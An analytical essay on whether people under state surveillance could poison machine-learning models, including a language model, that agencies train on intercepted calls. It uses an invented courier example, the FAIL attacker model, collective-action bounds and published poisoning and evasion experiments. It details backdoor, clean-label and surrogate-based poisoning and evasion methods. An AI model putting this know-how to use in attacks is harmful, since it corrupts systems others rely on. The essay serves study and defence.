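# Whether surveillance targets can know enough about collection and retraining to poison intelligence models

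## How intelligence models come to learn from the people they watch

Intelligence agencies intercept phone calls and messages, along with their metadata, which records who called whom, when, from where and on which device. Some agencies also use this material to train machine-learning models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Israel's Unit 8200 has trained a language model on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations, as +972 Magazine reported in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). The people under surveillance therefore produce part of the training data, and in principle they could put false material in it. Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns something false or useless.

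The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack by someone who controls a subset of the training data. A surveillance target (the state, armed group or person under watch) does not have that control. It decides what to say and do on its own phones, but the agency decides in secret what to keep, how to label it and whether to train a model on it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, argues that an adversary can influence a classified model without breaching a classified network, because corrupting a widely reused public dataset can be enough. That argument does not extend easily to interception, because nobody outside the agency can check whether its data includes their phone call, whereas anyone can download a public dataset and look for their own page.

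### One call, from the phone to the model

In an invented example, the commanders of an armed group distrust phones, so eight couriers carry their messages on memory cards between a hill town and a port. The couriers own phones for family and small arrangements, and an intelligence agency wants a model to pick couriers out of the region's phone users by metadata showing their journeys, their short calls and the hours their handsets are off. One evening a courier rings a shopkeeper in the port and says the bread will be late.

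The call first has to travel along a channel, a route by which the agency obtains material, such as one phone network, messaging service or satellite. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) described how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chose among roughly 100,000 "bearers", the separate data streams carried by fibre-optic cables. GCHQ could reach a small percentage of them and tapped only a fraction of those at any one time. The published report leaves the percentages blank. GCHQ surveyed the traffic on bearers for a few seconds or minutes and picked those likely to have the most intelligence value. If the courier's call goes over a bearer the agency isn't tapping, the agency doesn't get it. It may still have other data about him, since agencies also buy data from commercial suppliers, a practice that the European think tank interface has examined.

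Intelligence agencies discard most of the traffic on the links they tap. One of GCHQ's main systems compared the traffic with a list of selectors, which are identifiers such as phone numbers that belong to known targets, and automatically discarded every communication that did not match. A second system, which worked on fewer links and used more complicated criteria, also discarded most of the traffic, then searched the rest for items worth showing to an analyst. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that an agency may also filter out types of traffic that are unlikely to interest it before this stage.

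American practice under Section 702, the law by which the US government compels American providers to hand over foreigners' communications, is narrower. The program targets individuals, and since 2017 it has not collected messages that mention a target but are not to or from one, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). If the shopkeeper's nephew emails a friend a false story about the courier, and neither the nephew nor the friend is a target, the program does not collect that email.

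If the couriers stage activity on a new phone with no history, the phone may match no selector, in which case the agency won't collect it. The agency will collect calls from a phone on its selector list, but the phone is on that list because the agency already suspects its owner.

Material that survives selection is stored for a retention period, during which it remains available for training. The Committee's report also leaves the retention periods for content and metadata blank. US agencies must delete raw Section 702 material after a set period, whatever the nationality of the people talking, according to the intelligence community's booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, which does not give the period there. Defense Department rules allow at most five years for unevaluated information about Americans, as Feldman (2026) notes in *The Collection Fallacy*, but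 the courier is not American, so he can learn little from that limit.

The Intelligence and Security Committee found that GCHQ's analysts never looked at the vast majority of communications that matched a known target's selector. It was also surprised to learn that bulk interception was valuable mainly for metadata and for characteristics that computers derived from the content, rather than for reading what people wrote. The agency's courier model may therefore depend entirely on the two phone numbers, the time of the call and the nearest mast, and not at all on the mention of bread. If so, a courier who lies in his calls but keeps travelling the same road leaves the useful data accurate.

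Each training example then gets a label, in this case "courier" or "not a courier". Software may transcribe and translate the call first, and an error at that stage can change the meaning before anyone judges it. Unit 8200 already uses smaller language models for transcription and translation, according to +972 Magazine. The label might come from an analyst, a list of known couriers or another model's prediction. In every case the agency controls the label, even though the surveillance target produces the example. NIST calls attacks under this restriction "clean-label" and considers them realistic wherever the attacker doesn't control labelling. Its example is malware detection, where an attacker can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or some other external method will determine the file's label.

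The restriction can make a poisoning attempt backfire. Suppose the couriers start to live like taxi drivers, with many short trips and many short calls. If the agency has already labelled their phones "courier", the model learns to associate taxi drivers' habits with couriers, which harms taxi drivers. The couriers gain only if the agency has labelled those phones "not a courier", and they cannot see which label it used.

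Some models don't need such labels. An anomaly detector learns what is usual and flags the rest. A language model learns to predict text, so a call about bread is useful training data even if no analyst would care about it.

Before training, engineers clean the data. They put values on a common scale and remove unusual records and duplicates, so a hundred copies of one staged call may be reduced to one. Some cleaning methods test for poison directly. One that NIST describes adds each example in turn and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls. Hershkovitz points out that cleaning can also help the attacker, because it may remove surface irregularities that would have exposed a false example.

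Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the labels. One call among millions changes the weights very little. The effect of poisoning depends on the poison share, the fraction of the training data, or of one class in it, that the surveillance target produced to mislead the model. Eight couriers are a negligible part of a region's phone users, but they might be a large part of the examples labelled "courier".

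The agency may also use the call without training on it. An analyst's language model can search a database of intercepts and use what it finds without changing its weights. A false call in that database could mislead the analyst, but the model retains nothing of the call once somebody deletes the record. Feldman expects American agencies to favor this approach because of interim guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024. Under the guidance, an agency that modifies a large general-purpose model with data under its surveillance rules, such as information about Americans, must keep applying those rules on retention, querying and sharing. Feldman argues that cautious government lawyers will read this as ruling out in-house training, and that agencies will buy finished models or attach databases to them instead. This is a forecast about lawyers,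 and the guidance does not cover small classifiers like the courier model. If the forecast is right, though, some of the models that a surveillance target might hope to poison will not be trained on intercepts.

Engineers test the trained model on examples they held back from training. NIST notes that these tests usually reveal a general loss of accuracy, but a model with one narrow fault can pass. Hershkovitz describes the test data as clean, which is the normal assumption in the field. An agency that draws its test examples from the same intercepts as its training data cannot be sure they are clean. If it has wrongly labeled two couriers "not a courier" in both sets, the model will score higher for repeating the mistake.

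Once the model is in use, it scores new calls, and analysts act on some of the scores. Language models can also interpret what callers say, including colloquial or allusive speech that earlier search tools could not interpret, according to an article in Just Security. A remark about late bread that would once have gone unnoticed may therefore attract attention.

Phones, routes and habits change, so the agency eventually retrains the model, or trains it further, on newer data, which gives a poisoner a chance to corrupt it. NIST describes a similar risk in industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from daily operation because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period can teach the detector to accept them, and a later real attack goes unnoticed. The damage can last until the agency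 fully retrains the model, because engineers have no other reliable way to remove one document's influence from a model's weights, as Feldman explains. A deceptive phone call can therefore go on shaping the model after the agency has deleted the recording.

### Four ways to respond

Poisoning is only one of the couriers' options. The simplest is concealment, in which they deny the agency the signal by leaving their phones at home or giving up phones altogether. They don't need to understand the agency's model to do this, although eight handsets going silent on the same mornings is also a pattern.

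Evasion means altering a signal so that an already trained model misclassifies it. For example, a courier who has concluded that the model flags short calls and night journeys makes long calls and travels with the morning commuters. If he is right, the evasion works immediately and keeps working until the agency changes the model.

Traditional deception uses double agents, decoys or false radio traffic to give human analysts and commanders false evidence. For example, the group might let the agency overhear two couriers arranging a delivery on the coast road, so that the patrols go there while the real card travels inland.

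To poison the model, the couriers or people helping them behave in a certain way now so that a future version will learn the wrong distinction between couriers and everybody else.

The same act can fall under more than one of these headings. The call about the coast road deceives an analyst tonight and may be in a training set next year. Evasion can also become poisoning unintentionally. If the model misses the commuting courier and the agency then labels his phone "not a courier", the next version learns from that error. But if an informer has named him by then, the next version learns his new habits and the disguise stops working.

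### Three goals of poisoning

A poisoner may want to make the model less accurate overall until the agency stops trusting it, which NIST calls an availability attack. The crude method, mislabeling examples, may require changing a large percentage of the data, and couriers under surveillance don't label it. A general fall in accuracy is also the damage that routine monitoring is most likely to catch. But Hershkovitz warns that slow degradation in military support systems can be mistaken for natural drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes. The agency would then retrain the model without suspecting an attack.

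A poisoner may instead want to shift what the model treats as normal. If a few hundred villagers outside the group started travelling at night and switching off their phones, those habits would stop standing out, and the couriers would be harder to detect. The plant detectors failed this way. The method suits models that learn from unlabelled traffic, but it needs many people to take part.

The narrowest goal is to make the model ignore one person or pattern while it keeps working on everyone else. NIST calls this "targeted" poisoning, where the target is the example the attacker wants misread, not a person under surveillance. A related attack poisons a whole subpopulation, such as every phone that regularly moves between the hill town and the port. NIST reports that this requires little knowledge of the model and a number of false examples proportional to the size of the group. But in the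 versions it describes for text and tables, the attacker flips labels, which the couriers cannot do. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to give a wrong answer whenever a chosen signal appears, so the attacker must control both the training data and the later input. A courier has some control over both, since he makes the calls the agency trains on and the calls it later judges. However, a backdoor typically takes more false examples when the attacker doesn't control the labels.

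### Who is trying to find out

How much of this a surveillance target can discover depends on what kind of target it is. A state with its own intelligence service can recruit someone inside the agency, break into the agency's contractors' networks, intercept the agency's communications, and have specialists study the results for years. It can also have real military units send large amounts of false traffic over real networks.

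An armed group usually has less information than a state. It can read leaked documents and court records, question captured informers and perhaps find a sympathiser at a phone company, but it learns mainly from what happens to its own people. This is a form of feedback, meaning any sign of whether the agency collected a surveillance target's false material and whether that material had an effect. The feedback is hard to interpret because soldiers who stop a courier on the road may be acting on the model's output or a neighbour's tip, or may have stopped him by chance. If a state backs the group, it may share some of what it knows.

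A private person, such as a journalist or an activist, has little information beyond the public record. Data from one phone could poison only a tiny share of the training set, and the person may never learn whether the agency was watching. Hershkovitz counts low-resource actors among the plausible poisoners, which is reasonable for public datasets and shared model libraries because anyone can contribute to them. But a private person has no comparable access to models trained on intercepted communications.

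All three are said to need the same knowledge before poisoning becomes practical. They need to know which channels the agency collects, because a false call on any other line is wasted. They need to know which models learn from those channels, and which features and labels those models use, or they may end up like the couriers who got the taxi drivers arrested. They also need to know when the models are retrained. If the agency trains in March on calls up to the end of January, a false call in February won't reach a model until the next round, and its retention period may have run out by then.

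## Theory: what a poisoner has to know

Researchers who study poisoning often divide attackers into white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, including its training data, and black-box attackers, who know none of its internals. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, considered this division too coarse. A commercial malware detector, for example, may combine a published design with private training data, and some of its inputs may be public while others are secret. Their FAIL model therefore describes an attacker by features, algorithm, instances and leverage.

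### The four parts of FAIL

Features are the measurements a model takes from each example. For the courier model, they might include how many short calls a phone makes and how long it is off. Suciu and colleagues observe that the security industry often hides the features of its models rather than the algorithm. But a courier who changes his habits may still change a secret feature, even if he has never heard of it.

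The algorithm is the procedure that turns examples into a model. An attacker who doesn't know it can use a different one to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the real model. He then looks for false examples that corrupt the surrogate and hopes they corrupt the real model too.

Instances are the labelled training examples that the attacker can see. The couriers know their own calls and perhaps their relatives' calls, while the agency may hold the whole region's. A surrogate trained on so little data can miss patterns that the agency's model detects, so the attacker may overestimate how well his false examples work.

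Leverage means the features that the attacker can change. A courier can choose when he calls the shopkeeper, but not where the phone masts stand or how often his mother calls him. The features he can't change may cancel the effect of the ones he can, and then he needs more false examples. Suciu and colleagues tested this kind of limit on a program that predicts, partly from Twitter posts, which software flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker can post as much as he likes about a flaw, but he can't alter its entry in the public databases that the program also uses, or stop other people posting about it.

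Unlike many attackers, the couriers know in advance which examples they want the model to misread, because those examples are their own future journeys and calls. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers, found that some poisoning attacks work only if the attacker has this knowledge.

### What interception adds

FAIL was built for attackers who can get their examples into the training set, even if someone else labels them. For a surveillance target, getting examples into the set is most of the difficulty, so the target must also know about channel, selection, labelling, timing and feedback.

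A surveillance target is weaker than the black-box attackers in most research because it gets no feedback. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because the attacker can use the same interface as an ordinary user, submitting examples and reading the answers. Nobody outside the agency can submit a phone record to its courier model and read the score. Couriers also have no service for checking how their records are labeled, but malware authors do. Suciu and colleagues submitted doctored Android apps to VirusTotal, the public scanning service that supplied the labels in their experiment. Among the doctored apps whose originals still passed as harmless, 89% passed too.

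The three goals of poisoning require different amounts of this knowledge. The table's rows on features, algorithm and instances reflect what published attacks usually assume, and the other rows follow from how intercepts become training data.

| | Lower the model's overall accuracy | Shift what counts as normal | Hide one person or pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features** | Usually | The habits that the detector measures | Those that set the person apart |
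| **Algorithm** | Usually, against neural networks | Little | Roughly; a surrogate may do |
| **Instances** | Usually the real training data | How common the habit already is | Examples similar to the person's own |
| **Leverage** | Over a sizeable share of all the data | Over the habits of many people | Over a few features, but the right ones |
| **Channel** | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| **Selection** | Needed | Less, if the detector trains on unselected traffic | Needed |
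| **Labelling** | Needed if the model uses labels | Not needed | Needed if the model uses labels |
| **Timing** | Whether the agency retrains | Whether the agency retrains | Whether it retrains, and when the new model enters service |
| **Feedback** | Useful | Useful | Essential |

Lowering a model's overall accuracy requires more knowledge than other poisoning goals, such as shifting what the model treats as normal. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, report that attackers who have only the training data often fail against deep neural networks. Their stronger attack also requires the model and its training procedure, and a surveillance target normally has none of the three.

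Hiding one person depends most on feedback because a mistake is so dangerous. A courier who wrongly believes the model no longer flags him will carry a phone he would otherwise have left at home.

### Five chances in a row

Suppose the couriers' friends stage a batch of calls. The agency has to collect the batch (C), its selection has to keep it (S), the batch has to receive a useful label (L), it has to be present when the agency trains (T), and it has to have the intended effect on the model (E). The chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the batch has passed all the earlier stages:

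$$P(\text{success}) = P(C)\,P(S \mid C)\,P(L \mid C,S)\,P(T \mid C,S,L)\,P(E \mid C,S,L,T)$$

No agency publishes these probabilities, so the following figures are invented:

$$0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \approx 3.4\%$$

None of the five probabilities looks hopelessly low, but multiplied together they leave the couriers about one chance in thirty. If the couriers learned enough about selection to raise the second figure from 0.3 to 0.9, their chance would triple to about 10%. Learning the retraining date could at best raise the fourth figure from 0.7 to 1, which would bring their chance to 4.8%. On these numbers, the agency should guard its selection rules much more carefully than its retraining dates.

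A secret's value depends on how far a leak would let the surveillance target raise the corresponding factor, so the smallest factor doesn't always mark the most valuable secret. The 0.4 for effect is also low, but it depends partly on how much data everybody else produces, which no leak changes.

The factors also affect one another. The easiest way to get a call selected is to make it on a phone the agency already watches. But its owner is already a suspect, so the chance that the agency labels the phone "not a courier" might drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The total would then be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 2%, which is worse than before the couriers learned anything. They get the full 10% only if they can be collected without being suspected. The secret most worth protecting is therefore where the agency gets its examples of innocent people, rather than the selection rules as a whole.

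Whether the couriers can make up for ignorance by trying repeatedly depends on what the 0.3 means. If the agency keeps a random 30% of such batches, ten separate batches give a 97% chance that it keeps at least one. If the 0.3 instead expresses the couriers' uncertainty about whether the agency's rule covers calls of this sort at all, the agency keeps either all ten batches or none, and the chance stays at 30%. Most of what a surveillance target doesn't know about channels, selection and labels is of this second sort, so persistence helps little, though timing is an exception.

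### When the retraining date matters

If an agency keeps its material for five years and retrains every 90 days on everything it holds, a stored message is available to about 20 training runs. The couriers can therefore send the message on any day, and they gain nothing at this stage from knowing when the agency retrains.

Knowing when data will be collected helps a poisoner a great deal if the poisoned material is soon removed. False edits to an online encyclopedia, for example, may last only an hour if volunteers undo them quickly. Suppose a collector copies the encyclopedia once a month, at a time the vandal doesn't know. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the chance that the copy includes a false edit is about 1 in 720, or 0.14%. A vandal who knew the hour could raise that chance to near certainty.

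If material stays available for a time $R$ and the agency trains at intervals of $T$, a message sent at a random time has a chance of $R/T$ of being present for a training run, or is certain to be present if $R$ is longer than $T$. Knowing the training date can multiply that chance by at most $T/R$. That factor is 720 in the encyclopedia case, while in the five-year case the message is certain to be present anyway. Intercepts that pass selection usually resemble the five-year case. Raw traffic in a buffer that the agency overwrites within hours would be closer to the encyclopedia case.

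A group that sends material steadily doesn't need to know when the agency will copy the buffer, even if the material is short-lived. If the group stages a call every hour, one will always be in the buffer when the agency makes its copy, although that single call will be mixed in with everyone else's traffic from the same hour.

The retention period sets an upper limit on $R$, because engineers may train on less than the agency keeps. If they use only the most recent 90 days, each message appears in one run instead of 20. If every run draws a random 1% of a five-year store, a message has about an 18% chance of appearing in at least one of the 20 runs. Both practices make poisoning harder, but the couriers still have no reason to find out the date.

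Long retention lets a false message in on any date, but it also dilutes the poison, so a short campaign is unlikely to have much influence. If the volume of traffic is constant, 90 days' worth makes up about a twentieth of a five-year training set. A campaign that supplied 4% of the examples for one quarter would therefore supply about 0.2% of the whole set. To reach 4% of the whole set at that rate, the couriers' friends would have to keep going for five years.

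The date still determines when the effect begins. A message that arrives the day after a training run won't be used until the next run, 89 days later, and then the engineers have to test the new model and put it into service. If the couriers are planning one important delivery, they need to know which version of the model will be used to monitor the road that week.

They also need to know whether the agency will retrain its model. As Lu and colleagues point out, injected data can affect a model only if the owner retrains it after collecting the data. If the agency trained its courier model once and never retrained it, no later call can poison it, even if the agency keeps the recording. A surveillance target therefore gains much more from learning that an agency retrains at all than from learning which day it does so.

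### How large a group has to be

False examples in the training data change a model only if there are enough of them. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how many are needed when a group, such as freelancers, wants to influence the platform that ranks them. A fraction $\alpha$ of the population joins the group, and its members alter their own data by a common rule. The platform then trains on everyone's data. The group wants the model to give a chosen label whenever the input contains a chosen signal, such as an unusual character in a résumé.

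The other important quantity is $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi), the share of ordinary data in which the signal already occurs. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change the behavior they predict, gives the result in its simplest form:

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

$S(\alpha)$ is the share of cases in which the signal produces the label the group wants. The proof uses the fact that when training examples look exactly alike, the best possible model gives the label most of them carry. The group's examples with the signal make up a share $\alpha$ of the whole dataset, all with the wanted label, and everyone else's make up $(1-\alpha)\xi$. The group can fail to get its label only on versions of the signal where outsiders' examples match or outnumber its own, and the term subtracted in the formula is an upper limit on how often that can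 happen.

A small group can succeed as long as its signal is much rarer than the group itself. Suppose that 1% of a region's phones belong to the group and that only one ordinary phone in a thousand shows the calling pattern it uses as a signal. The formula then guarantees success in at least 90% of cases. If one ordinary phone in a hundred shows the pattern, the guarantee falls to 1%. The formula gives a minimum, so the group might do better, but it can't count on that.

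Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on a model that reads freelancers' résumés and lists their skills. When they changed both the text and the label, altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés was enough to control the model's output. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés in the class they wanted the model to choose. Even then, they could get the model to include that class among its answers but couldn't reliably get it ranked first.

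The couriers are in the harder position because the agency assigns the labels. In the version of the theory for this case, only members who already have the wanted label add the signal, and the guarantee weakens as that label becomes rarer. For the courier model, these members would have to be people the agency already considers innocent.

The theory also assumes the platform receives all the group's data. Freelancers know the platform has their résumés because they uploaded them. The first, second and fourth probabilities in the five-stage chain are all 1, and the formula describes only what comes afterwards.

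However, the group needs to know almost nothing about the algorithm. The formula applies to any model that learns the data well, and the better the model learns, the stronger the guarantee. For models that learn imperfectly, the bound has an extra term, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in a 2024 revision. Consistent with the bound, models in the experiments that had trained for less time were harder to influence. An agency therefore can't expect much protection from keeping its algorithm secret.

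### Knowing about everyone else's data

The group does need to know something about other people. It has to know how rare its signal is to judge whether it is large enough. It needs to know more if it wants the model to ignore a feature, such as the hours when a phone is off. In that case, Hardt and colleagues have each member report the label most common among people who are similar in every other respect. This requires statistics on the whole population, which they suggest the members could estimate by pooling their data.

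Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, object that a real group doesn't know the quantities in these formulas. They add that members may run risks by altering their data and will want some assurance before they start. They propose formulas that use only numbers a group can calculate from its pooled data, but they assume that the members are a random sample of the population and that the group knows how many people are in the training set. They consider the second assumption undemanding because, for example, polling institutes usually publish how many people they survey.

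An intelligence agency publishes no such number, and couriers are hardly a random sample of phone users. Even if they were, there are too few of them. The margin of error that Gauthier and colleagues use for an estimate from $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At a risk of 5%, eight couriers who try to estimate how common a habit is must allow for an error of 43 percentage points. With 8,000 people the margin would be 1.4 points. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that large platforms may be more vulnerable than small ones, because the same percentage of a larger population is a larger group with better estimates. By the same reasoning, a state that can observe millions of its own citizens' phones is far better placed than an armed group.

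Other people may also be altering the data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the guarantees to several groups whose aims may conflict. This case is closer to a real border region, where smugglers and rival factions have their own reasons to disguise their calls.

Whether a poisoner has seen the rest of the training data can decide whether the attack works. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves this for a problem it constructs, in which two attackers may add the same number of false examples to make a statistical model rely on an irrelevant feature. A standard method for picking out the few relevant features withstands the attacker who hasn't seen the training set but not the one who has. In experiments, attackers who had seen only part of the data could also be much weaker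 than those who had seen all of it.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single false example can plant a backdoor in a linear model even if the attacker knows none of the training examples. This result is compatible with the 2020 paper's, despite seeming to point the other way, because the two attackers face different amounts of resistance. The attacker in the 2020 paper has to overcome a method designed to discard irrelevant features. The single example in the 2025 paper does the least damage to the model's other answers when ordinary data doesn't vary at all in the direction the example uses, which is an extreme case of the rare signal in the résumé experiment.

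Not knowing other people's data therefore hinders a poisoner little if the signal is very rare and a lot if it has to compete with common patterns. But a very rare calling pattern among the couriers is the kind of record that engineers remove as an outlier and that an analyst might find suspicious.

### When hiding a model costs its owner accuracy

So far in this section, secrecy has only helped the agency, but *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can also hurt a model's owner. The paper's main example is a bank that uses a model to approve or reject loan applications. The bank expects applicants to improve their figures before applying, for instance by opening extra credit cards, and has designed the model to allow for this. Applicants can respond to the real rule if the bank publishes the model, but otherwise they have to guess the rule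 from what happened to their friends.

Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess of its rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, secrecy makes the bank's decisions worse. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them with first showing that this can happen.

A bank that expects applicants to polish their figures sets a higher bar. A creditworthy applicant who knows the rule makes the necessary adjustment and gets the loan. One who guesses the rule wrong adjusts the wrong thing, or too little, and the bank turns him down. Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret can turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass.

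Some of these people deserve to fail, so rejecting them corrects a mistake the bank would otherwise have made. If the bank would wrongly decide 5% of cases under the published rule, secrecy can correct at most that 5%. If secrecy changes the outcome for more than 10% of applicants, most of the changes must therefore be new mistakes. In general, secrecy lowers accuracy whenever the share of changed outcomes is more than twice the error rate under the published rule. It can also lower accuracy when the share is smaller.

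Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending website. When each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 results each, secrecy still raised it by about 4 points. Applicants who had seen 128 results sometimes changed their figures in apparently arbitrary directions, and many of those who had seen 1,024 changed them in the right direction but not by enough. Couriers who try to work out a model from their colleagues' arrests have far less information than these applicants did. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy made the model more accurate.

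Secrecy is likely to help an agency hunting couriers. It hurts a bank because so many honest applicants are trying to meet the bank's standard for a loan. The agency's equivalent of granting a loan is classifying someone as "not a courier", but most villagers don't know that the courier model exists and make no effort to satisfy it. If only the couriers adapt, everyone whose outcome changes is someone the agency wants to catch, so secrecy can only improve its accuracy.

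The result would be different in a region where everyone knows about the surveillance and tries to look harmless. Suppose the villagers hear rumours that night calls lead to arrests and stop using their phones after dark, while the model treats phones that go silent as suspicious. The agency would then flag many innocent people because it had kept its rule secret.

The theorem concerns evasion rather than poisoning. The bank trains its model on unaltered data, and applicants change their figures only afterwards, so the theorem does not support the idea that an agency could protect itself from poisoning by publishing its model.

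### Which secrets are safe to rely on

Cryptographers have been suspicious of secret designs since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle now holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". An army can change a key in a day, but replacing a compromised machine in every unit may take years.

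Researchers have said much the same about classifiers. "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem," according to an early paper on strategic classification that Ghalme and colleagues quote, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the model's decisions. The work on collective action supports this view where the algorithm is the secret, because a group can plant a signal without knowing how the model works.

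But the secrets that hinder a surveillance target most lie outside the algorithm, in collection, selection and labelling, and some are easier to replace than others. The agency can quickly change its retraining date or add or drop a selector. It can also draw a new random sample of stored calls for every training run, and that sample is the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key. But access to a cable or a phone company may take years to arrange. If that access becomes public, a target can avoid the channel, or feed it false material, for as long as the agency depends on it. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, the agency should plan as though its enemies already know its channels.

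The agency would then need protections that work without secrecy. One is to take labels from a source the surveillance target doesn't write, such as the testimony of captured couriers. Even if the group knew all about this practice, it couldn't get a courier's phone labelled "not a courier" by changing how he uses it.

An agency can follow the cryptographers' example only in part. Some ciphers have a mathematical proof of security under stated conditions, but NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Engineers mostly adopt defences against poisoning because they seem to work in tests, and a new attack may defeat them. An agency that loses its secrets therefore has no proven defence to fall back on, so it has a stronger reason than a cipher designer to keep its methods hidden.

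## Experiments: what happens when the attacker knows less

Suciu and colleagues measured the value of secrecy by withholding one kind of knowledge from the attacker at a time. The attacker used what he still knew to train a surrogate model and prepared his attacks against it. The researchers then counted how many of those attacks also worked on the real model. They tested evasion on a network that reads handwritten digits. They tested poisoning on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as dogs and ships, and on a program that detects malicious Android apps.

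The poisoner wanted the model to misclassify one particular item, for instance to label one malicious app as harmless. He gave harmless apps some of the malicious app's features, so that a detector trained on them would associate those features with harmless apps. His altered apps could make up at most 0.5% of the training set.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that worked on the surrogate, followed by the percentage that worked on the real model if the attacker launched all of them.

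| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 → 80 | 78 → 74 | 50 → 50 |
| Knowledge of most features | 86 → 7 | 84 → 74 | 79 → 5 |
| Knowledge of the algorithm | 99 → 10 | 83 → 68 | 42 → 42 |
| Part of the training data | 93 → 18 | 73 → 76 | 69 → 27 |
| Control over most features | 80 → 4 | 80 → 72 | 32 → 32 |

Evasion depended heavily on what the attacker knew. When he couldn't see the outer 62% of each picture, 86% of his attacks fooled the surrogate model but only 7% fooled the real one. Poisoning held up much better on photographs, where 67% to 79% of attacks worked on the real model in each of the eleven versions of the test. The evasion and poisoning tests used different pictures and networks, which may account for some of the gap.

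The photograph test also favored the attacker. The researchers updated a trained network with small batches of 32 pictures. They tried poisoning 4, 16 or all 32 and kept whichever mixture worked best. Even 4 pictures are an eighth of the batch, and eight couriers could hardly supply that share of the data in an agency's update. The features the attacker couldn't see were the edges of the photographs, which often matter less than the middle.

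The courier model is more like the Android detector, since both work from a list of separate measurements. Hiding features from the attacker reduced his success against that detector the most. When he knew only a fifth of the features, 79% of his attacks worked on the surrogate but only 5% worked on the real detector. Even when he knew 60% of the features, only 13% worked. Not knowing the algorithm lowered his success much less, from 50% to 42%. This agrees with the theory of collective action, in which a group needs to know little about the algorithm.

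Seeing the real training examples helped the attacker surprisingly little. He succeeded 27% of the time with a tenth of the detector's own training apps, and 24% of the time with the same number of other apps from the same population. The couriers have no comparable sample of phone records. A state that runs its own phone networks could perhaps collect one, but it would still have to guess how the agency had labelled the records.

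Suciu and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker can alter only some features. One model they attacked predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, based partly on public blacklists of computers that had sent spam or attacked others. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The attacker planned to break into one organisation and wanted the model to expect no breach there, so he tampered with the blacklist records of up to 50 organisations that hadn't suffered one. His attacks worked 5% of the time when he could alter only a limited number of the features that track these records over time, and 63% of the time when he had wider control. Limited control also hampered the attack on the model that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, where 6% of attempts succeeded.

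For the couriers, who also control only part of their own data, this is a discouraging result.

One defence in the breach test trained separate models on data from different periods and had them vote on which training examples looked suspicious. This approach assumes that a poisoning campaign is short and contaminates only a few periods. It corrected 55% of the errors the attacks had caused, but the model's performance dropped to 91% of its original level. Intercepts are dated, so an agency could use the same defence, though it would work less well against a group that had been staging calls for years.

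### RAND's tests of evasion

The American research organisation RAND ran a larger set of experiments. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from US sensors that feed automated analysis. They first measured how much the enemy needed to know. Their model sorted small photographs with 73% accuracy, and the attacker could digitally alter every pixel of a picture.

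An attacker with a copy of the model cut its accuracy by 65 percentage points, to 8%. One who had the training data and the network's design, but not its weights, cut it by 63 points. An attacker with only the design cut it by 58 points, and one with only the training data cut it by 57. An attacker who had neither and guessed the design wrongly still cut accuracy by 55 points, to 18%. When the researchers also blurred this attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different cameras, the reduction in accuracy was only two points smaller.

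Ignorance therefore did little to hinder RAND's attacker, whereas it ruined most of the evasion attempts in the earlier digit test. One likely reason is that RAND counted any wrong answer as a success, while the attacker in the digit test needed a particular one. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that the photographs in their collection are so alike that anyone who trains on a sample gets much the same model. Couriers who trained a surrogate on their relatives' phone records would not get such a close match to the real model.

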